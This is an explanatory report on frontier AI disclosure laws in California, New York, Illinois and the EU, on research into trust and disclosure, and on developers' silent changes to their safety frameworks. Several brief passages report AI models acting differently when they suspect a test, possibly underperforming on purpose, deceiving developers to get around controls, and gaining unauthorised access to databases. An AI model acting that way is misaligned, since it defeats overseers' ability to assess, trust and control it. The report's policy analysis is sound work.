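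However, people may trust an algorithm more because they value the government's effort to explain it, whatever the explanation contains. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, which found that any form of explanation for an algorithm's recommendation increased trust. This could help an agency that wants public support, but if a poor explanation reassures people as much as a good one, the extra trust isn't well placed.

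### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also fail by lowering trust too little. A doctor may disclose a financial interest in a treatment so that the patient can be more skeptical of the advice. This protects the patient only if the patient discounts the advice enough and the doctor doesn't make it more biased.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both conditions with jars of coins. Some participants saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers, who could examine the jar closely, sent them a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the guessers were accurate, and others when the guessers guessed high. When advisers were paid for high guesses, the researchers told some of the guessers about this conflict of interest, and the advisers knew whether the guessers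 would be told.

| How advisers earned money | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| From high guesses, undisclosed | $20 | $17 |
| From high guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the guessers more wary. They guessed about $6 below the advice, compared with $3 when they didn't know about the advisers' conflict of interest. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, which more than offset the extra caution. Guessers earned less than they would have without disclosure, and advisers earned more.

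Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. Some may have inflated their advice because they expected the other person to discount it. Others may have felt free to mislead because they had given fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in follow-up experiments and found that each can make advice more biased.

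Disclosure can also create social pressure. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. Patients, however, usually learn of a surgeon's conflict from the surgeon and decide in the surgeon's presence.

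A coin-jar experiment leaves out much that might keep a real adviser honest, such as a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputations to a similar experiment and found that compulsory disclosure could still make the problem worse. Disclosure has worked better in other experiments, especially where participants got feedback or could punish bad advice. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that disclosure works best in experiments that make deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. A doctor with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe in the treatment, so the patient would have no lie to detect.

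Disclosure requirements can still improve advisers' conduct when advisers are able to avoid conflicts of interest. In a 2014 study, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between incentives that would create a conflict and incentives that wouldn't. Advisers who would have to disclose any conflict were more likely to avoid one. The requirement improved their conduct before anyone had to interpret a disclosure, much as some chemical companies acted before the public had seen their emissions figures.

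These experiments apply better to disclosures of a conflict of interest than to direct information such as a restaurant's hygiene score or a salt reading from a river, which readers can use without estimating anyone's bias. In the coin jar experiment, guessers who learned that the adviser wanted a high figure still didn't know how many dollars to subtract. Readers face a similar problem when a company admits in a safety report that it tested its own product, because they must decide how far to discount the result.

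### Trust in AI developers

Few people say they trust the companies that build AI. *Few People Trust AI*, a survey by the consultancy Caliber, found that 17 percent of women and 22 percent of men trusted AI companies to use their technology responsibly and in the public interest. TokenFeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else* reports a figure of 15 percent from a survey by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. When Anthropic asked what would do most to ensure that AI benefits humanity, the most popular answers were making companies legally liable for harm (47 percent) and putting safety ahead of growth (44 percent).

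Opinions of the technology are more favorable. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who thought AI products did more good than harm rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025. These figures are compatible, because someone can find a chatbot useful and still think its maker reckless. The wording of the question also matters. For its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Morning Consult asks whether people trust each brand "to do the right thing", which could mean keeping their data private or not building a dangerous model.

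O'Neill would look at what people do as well as what they tell pollsters. A person who relies on a chatbot to draft a letter, for example, shows some trust in it for that purpose. But O'Neill herself accepts that actions are poor evidence of trust or mistrust where people have no choice, and closing an account doesn't let anyone opt out of the risk that a powerful model might help someone attack a power grid.

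In Caliber's survey, 26 percent of both men and women agreed that they were more likely to trust a company that was transparent about how it used AI. JUST Capital, which rates companies on responsible business practices, found that Americans' highest priorities for AI included preventing harm, keeping humans in charge and protecting personal data. It infers that companies would gain public support by explaining their safeguards. But neither organisation gave people such information to see whether their opinions changed, and people are often wrong about what would change their minds.

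The nearest experiment is *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025), which asked 600 people in Singapore to rate imaginary AI companies from short descriptions that varied five features. Companies that gave selective explanations of how their technology worked scored 0.87 points higher than companies that gave none, and those that gave full explanations scored 1.82 points higher. The baseline, a company with the worst description on every feature, scored about 2.9 points. Following international standards instead of its own raised a company's rating by 0.62 points.

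These effects are large, but participants read only that the company provided an explanation and never saw one, so the experiment measured the value of a reputation for openness. The descriptions also left out the bad news that real safety reports contain. More worryingly, participants gave companies almost no extra credit (0.14 points) for technology that could cope with various complex situations. Prissé and colleagues think people assumed that the technology would work well enough for their own needs. If real customers think the same way, a company could gain more trust by publishing explanations than by making its product more reliable.

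Xu and Dong (2026), in *The responsibility to inform*, showed 270 Americans and 275 people in China messages from AI companies that varied in transparency. The more transparent messages made people in both countries more willing to engage with the companies' products, apparently because the companies seemed more informative and accountable. However, willingness to engage with a product differs from trust in the company. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in 2025 that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI for a task, but that result concerns AI's users rather than its developers.

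No published experiment appears to have shown people an AI developer's real safety disclosures and measured how their trust in the developer changed. A good test would use disclosures from several developers and check whether trust shifted towards the more careful ones, as it did between the two dentists. Someone would first have to establish independently which developers were more careful, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether a change in trust was deserved.

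## What the law now makes frontier AI developers disclose

By 2025 the leading AI developers were publishing documents on how they would handle dangerous models, but they chose what to include and could stop publishing at any time. California's legislature thought some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public, and in September 2025 the state enacted SB 53, which required developers to publish these documents. New York and Illinois have since copied most of the law. The European Union had already imposed similar duties under its AI Act.

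### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That much computing would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, nearly four months. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

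The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, small-scale fraud or harm to children's mental health.

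Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits these risks. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself, but it must follow its framework or risk a fine, so in effect it writes its own conduct standard. It can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

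Whenever a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already issued with new models. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

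Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, large developers normally send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Without this requirement, officials might not learn about a powerful model until its release, even though the company could already be using it to write code or run experiments.

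All frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Model theft and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Developers must report a near miss only when a model deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

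New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) follows California's law almost word for word but is stricter in a few places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, and companies must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, and can't legally operate a frontier model in the state without one. Nobody has to approve the model, so this requirement isn't a licence.

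New York also created an office, which the large developers fund, in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The office can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation. This power may be the most useful difference, since disclosure rules tend to become less effective unless somebody keeps improving them.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three laws as an emerging common model. Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which should make it easier for outsiders to compare companies.

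### Audits and whistleblowers

Illinois has gone furthest beyond disclosure by requiring outside audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has complied with the law's publication and safety-framework duties. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid note-taking.

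The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat, and Illinois has adopted none of the remedies tested there: random assignment, central payment and surprise re-checks. State officials are entitled only to a redacted report. A finding of perfect compliance may also mean only that the developer follows a weak framework.

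Andrew Gounardes, the New York state senator who introduced the RAISE amendment, has also proposed a bill on third-party verification of developers' compliance.

California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Other staff rely on the states' general whistleblower laws. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In California, if an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

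### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data and give technical information to firms that build on the model. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations (a tenth of the American threshold), the company must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026.

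A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the Act's requirements another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. The research group GovAI (2026) notes that the report includes a description of how the company intends the model to behave. Signatories need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where the summaries help to assess or reduce the risks.

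European law therefore entitles the public to less information than California law does, but it entitles officials to more. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and, if the danger is serious enough, have the Commission restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. None of these American state laws gives officials comparable powers over frontier models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
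|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for ownership statements; January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As California | All general-purpose models; heavier duties usually above 10^25 operations |
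| What the public sees | Safety framework; transparency report for each model | As California | As California, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Training-data summary; some safety summaries under the Code |
| What goes to government | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | As California, plus ownership statement | As New York | Full framework, model reports, technical documents, incident reports |
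| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit | Outside evaluation in most cases under the Code |
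| Whistleblowers | Specific protection | No specific section | Specific protection | General EU whistleblower law |

### Trust but verify

SB 53 grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a broader bill to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a policy of "trust but verify".

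The case for trusting companies to design their own safeguards is that they know far more about their models than any official does. A legislature that wrote the safeguards itself would have worse information, and AI changes quickly enough that its rules might soon be out of date.

The case for verification comes mainly from the tobacco and oil industries. Cigarette makers confirmed in private research that smoking was harmful, while paying for campaigns to make the science look unsettled. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company kept calling such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show their evidence and have it independently checked. They want much of it to be public, because journalists, academics and citizens often notice harm before a government does. They also had reason to think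 companies wouldn't volunteer enough, since major developers in a 2024 index scored an average of 31 percent for transparency about how they reduced risks and 15 percent about their models' effects on the world.

The history of the tobacco industry supports verification more than publication. Good studies linking smoking to lung cancer were public by the early 1950s, but tobacco companies still managed to cast doubt on them. The report also describes transparency as necessary but insufficient.

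A California State Assembly committee analysis states that SB 53 was meant to implement the report, and calls the bill a "very light-touch approach". The law requires little verification. A developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but doesn't have to use any. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't authorise it to inspect a company or repeat its tests. The main check on false statements is that the attorney general can sue over one that is materially misleading, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

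*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If governments regulate before they understand a risk, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Disclosure gives them evidence while they decide. But Singer and colleagues think California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

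The new report leaves much to implementation, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Its writers' careers show how small this field is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report and write the new one, now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen, another of the writers, has joined the Office of Emergency Services. The new report discloses both moves. These moves don't make its argument wrong, but a state that wants independent verifiers will be recruiting from the same pool as developers.

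### Who is supposed to act on it

Customers are the obvious audience for the basic facts in a transparency report, particularly businesses that build products on a model and could switch to another. They are much less likely to act on the catastrophic-risk summaries, because the harm would fall mainly on other people. For example, a bank that uses a model to answer its customers' questions loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger make a weapon.

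The risk summaries are more useful to researchers and journalists, who can ask whether a test was hard enough or whether a company has dropped one it used to run. Investors might react to a report that pointed to lawsuits or a delayed release, as they did to imminent-danger orders at mines. But the state laws do little for investors specifically, and New York's ownership statements go to a regulator.

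Employees and prosecutors are best placed to use the frameworks. Suppose a company's framework promises two weeks of testing for whether a model can help with biological weapons, and a manager cuts this to three days to meet a launch date. No outsider could tell from a short summary, but a member of the testing team would know at once. Because the framework promised two weeks, that employee can report a broken legal duty to the attorney general, who can seek a fine, instead of complaining only that three days seemed too few. This works even if the public never reads the framework, but it requires specific promises, and a company that fears fines has a reason to keep its promises vague.

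Incident reports and summaries of internal risk go to emergency officials in California and Illinois, and to the new financial-services office in New York. All of them may pass incident reports on to other parts of government. Legislators will also get annual reports on incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The incident information in these reports will be anonymous and aggregated, so if there are only one or two incidents a year, legislators may learn little more than the number of incidents.

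In Illinois, prosecutors are again the most likely users of the audits, since only the attorney general can seek the fines. In the EU, developers write model reports for specialists at the AI Office, who can ask follow-up questions.

### Is disclosure too weak?

A company can comply with SB 53 while releasing a model it reports as dangerous, if its own framework allows it. Critics think this is absurd for risks on the scale of a pandemic. A restaurant that loses customers over a bad grade can then clean its kitchen, but a developer would have no chance to learn from a first mistake that caused a catastrophe.

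California's fines may also be too small to deter violations. The maximum for a single violation is $1 million, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every 18 hours or so. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue would gain $20 million by skipping a promised test and releasing a model a month early. It would profit even if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum for that violation. In the EU, it could be fined up to $60 million for failing to evaluate the model properly, which would deter it if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was above one in three.

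Defenders reply that nobody claimed disclosure was enough. The legislature wrote into SB 53 that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. Disclosure was what could pass after the SB 1047 veto, and it may produce the evidence for stronger rules. Developers also have reasons beyond the fine to keep their promises, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting their reputation with governments.

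This reply is reasonable, but it depends on warnings reaching the government before a disaster, and the state laws' definition of an incident makes that less likely. Singer and colleagues note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Developers would often have no duty to report these events, because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses. Widening the definition to include near misses would strengthen the "evidence" argument more than raising the fines would.

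### Does it burden small firms?

Small firms have the least reason to object to these disclosure rules. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations of computing would cost about $56 million, more than most start-ups can spend on one model. A start-up that adapts someone else's large model is probably not covered in California or New York, where a company counts as a frontier developer only if it uses, or plans to use, that much computing itself.

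A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue only needs to publish basic facts about each model and report incidents to the state. It also must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main fines in the three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that published nothing would not face them.

The more serious complaint is that a dangerous model could fall below the threshold as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. The legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

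Large companies face some duplication because they must file separately and pay a share of the administrative costs in both New York and Illinois. The common template limits this, since a company can write one framework for all three states and use 72 hours as its deadline for reporting incidents in each.

### Does it compel speech?

The most serious objection to these laws is constitutional. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak, and a disclosure requirement makes a company speak.

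Whether a disclosure law survives a court challenge depends largely on how strictly the court examines it. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the requirement is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the requirement. Courts have traditionally been more lenient with rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, which is why food label requirements are lawful.

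The social media company X has already won one such case. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it challenged AB 587, a California law that made large platforms report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that X was likely to succeed because the law forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions, but the ruling remains a precedent.

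Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data (CAIDP, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*). xAI argues that the law compels speech, destroys the value of trade secrets, and is unconstitutionally vague (Transformer, *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*). In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). But he applied a tougher test than courts usually apply to disclosure rules, and Lawfare reports his warning that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

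xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief on the other side, which argues that a few companies monopolise information about systems that shape public life, and that transparency laws can loosen their grip. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

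A broad ruling for xAI could endanger all three frontier laws, though some of their requirements look safer than others. A model's release date is a plain fact, but a framework is closer to what troubled the court in *X Corp.* because the company has to explain which abilities it considers dangerous and what it thinks should be done about them. California could answer that help with nerve gas is less politically contested than hate speech, that the company chooses its own thresholds, and that few state interests are more compelling than preventing mass death. The trade-secrets argument is weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013 because SB 53 expressly allows redaction, and the vagueness argument depends on AB 2013's wording. Transformer therefore expects a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness to do less damage to other laws. It also warns that even a win for California under intermediate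 scrutiny would make such lawsuits easier to bring.

### Congress and the states

When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president should pass something similar, according to Capitol News Illinois. They hadn't done so by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would go well beyond disclosure by letting a federal regulator block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

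Opponents of state AI regulation have tried to override it. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule also required independent audits.

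## What frontier AI developers have disclosed so far, and what followed

AI developers seem to have become more secretive in the year before California's SB 53 took effect. The main evidence is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest edition of a scorecard of what companies publish about their most important AI models. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth a point each, that cover the data and computing used to build a model, the model itself and its safety tests, and what happens after release. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

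The 17-point fall probably exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies, including the two that tied for last place. Companies had also cooperated more in 2024, when they filled in reports for the index and made new information public on about 17 indicators each. In 2025 only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent the year before.

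Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Harder questions can't easily explain drops that large, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lost only about 7 points on average.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. But companies that worked closely with the researchers also scored higher, so their effort could explain part of the gap. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that they want to avoid an embarrassing rank and see little to gain from a high one.

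A company could comply fully with SB 53 and still score poorly on this index. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing, how people use their models and how those models affect the economy, and SB 53 requires little disclosure on any of these.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a rating of safety frameworks. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Grades for safety frameworks ran from B− to F, according to the institute's two-page summary. The experts found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. The grades are judgements, and not all the experts are neutral, since one runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

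### Changes that developers don't announce

People can hold a developer to the commitments in its framework only if they know what those commitments currently are, and developers revise their frameworks often. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how well developers explain these revisions. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which came from seven of the developers.

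A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the developer will disclose or what happens as a result. For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. There were three possible answers:

- **Announced.** The reader would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta's changelog stated that its response to a "high" risk had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
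- **Partly announced.** The reader would know roughly what had changed but not how. Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework, without saying that reviews would now take place every twelve months instead of every six.
- **Silent.** The reader would learn nothing. OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

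The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account doesn't identify. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version doesn't. Developers published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent:

Strict rate: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64 percent

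Lenient rate: 118 / 392 = 30 percent

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
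| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Excluding them makes the industry look better. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be about 71 percent and the lenient rate 43 percent. However, a changelog can't reasonably be expected to list every small commitment. When Zhu counted changed sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, the rates fell to 49 and 20 percent.

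Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated AI progress, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020 to 2024 rate. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and when these are counted, just under half of all material changes were weakenings.

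By the strict measure, developers failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, there is no real difference, at 33 and 30 percent. Developers were therefore about as likely to leave out strengthenings as weakenings, but they described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu doesn't claim that this was deliberate. Changelog writers may be keener to explain what they added than what they relaxed.

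A redline, which is a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked, solves much of this problem because it omits no changes. Zhu tested one that Anthropic published for a small revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, while the two written summaries published with it did not identify two of them. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter and whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment.

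Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for its largest, the move to version 3.0 in February 2026. In an account of that revision running to more than 14,000 words, the company explained at length why it was loosening some promises, but it did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

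Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice requires a redline. A developer can use a general explanation to meet California's requirement to justify a change, or the Code's requirement to say how and why the framework changed. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect, but there is no sign that it made developers more forthcoming. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

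A serious weakness of the study is that no second person checked the coding. A Claude model helped with the first pass, other runs of Claude repeated it, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules, settled the disagreements. Two further Claude models agreed closely with the final results on which changes were material. On whether the developer had announced a change, their agreement was only about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion is 0.667. The lenient rate is especially uncertain because it was 53 percent until Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate hardly changed. Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, made all the AI coders. Zhu has published the texts and codes, so other people can redo the work.

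### What companies posted about their training data

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect at the same time as SB 53. Shen and colleagues examined what the largest companies posted. OpenAI published a short document saying it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, acknowledging that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, including how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues judged none of the three disclosures specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or privacy.

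They trace the disappointing result to three gaps. The specification gap is the difference between a law's goal and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their training data include copyrighted works, but a novelist wants to know whether the data include her novel. To find out, she would need a way to search the data for a given text, and no current law gives her one. Lobbying widened this gap. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the data, but legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" after companies raised concerns about trade secrets.

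It is hard to make companies fulfil their disclosure duties honestly. AB 2013 sets no standard format and names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general would probably have to sue under California's general unfair competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. The EU gives developers a template and can fine them millions of euros. But even a well-funded regulator would struggle to check a training data summary by questioning the model, because a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it and can produce, word for word, a passage that was never in its training data.

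The impact gap remains even if the summary is complete and true. Developers commonly train large models on as much of the internet as they can get, so a customer who objects to this may find that every good alternative was made the same way. That customer is in much the same position as a household that dislikes its water report. Shen and colleagues think such disclosures should be written for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can at least use them to pressure the whole industry.

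### Why a test result is harder to read than a ton of pollution

The risk summaries that SB 53 requires have no common unit of measurement, unlike reports of sulphur dioxide emissions, which every power station can give in tons and someone with a monitor can check. Each developer decides which tests to run, how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and what score counts as dangerous, so two companies can mean quite different things when they report that a model fell below the threshold for helping with a cyberattack.

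Even the number of attempts can decide the result. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts. If the developer tries the task 50 times, the chance of seeing no success at all is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36 percent

If a model succeeds at a task 2 percent of the time, the chance that it fails all of 500 attempts is almost zero. A report that the model "never succeeded" is therefore of little use unless it also gives the number of attempts. Even a 2 percent success rate matters if a criminal can run the model thousands of times.

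Wan and colleagues found that companies publish a wide range of evaluations but often describe their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some companies let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model that has already seen the answers will look more capable than it is, and in a test of safe behaviour the overlap could also make it look safer than it is.

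Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, whereas a chimney's emissions fall during an inspection only if its operator reduces them. AI models sometimes write during a test that they suspect it is one.

A test is a less reliable guide to how a model acts in real use if the model can distinguish the two and behaves better in the test. A model that treats every situation as a possible test could behave the same way in both, and the test would still be a fair guide. The problem is worse for tests of conduct than for tests of ability, because a model that solves a hard problem in a test has shown that it can, although one that fails might be deliberately underperforming.

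Independent testing deals with only part of this. It stops the developer from choosing an easy test, and Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Gujarat's re-checks relied on surprising the auditors, but an AI evaluator also has to keep the model from recognizing that it is being tested.

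### What changed in developers' conduct

The best-documented effect of the new laws is that companies wrote the documents the laws call for. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, with a section that closely follows SB 53's wording. On 30 December, two days before the law took effect, xAI replaced its risk management framework with a new frontier AI framework. The Future of Life Institute's experts observed that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The timing makes the laws a likely cause, though growing risks would also have given companies more to include.

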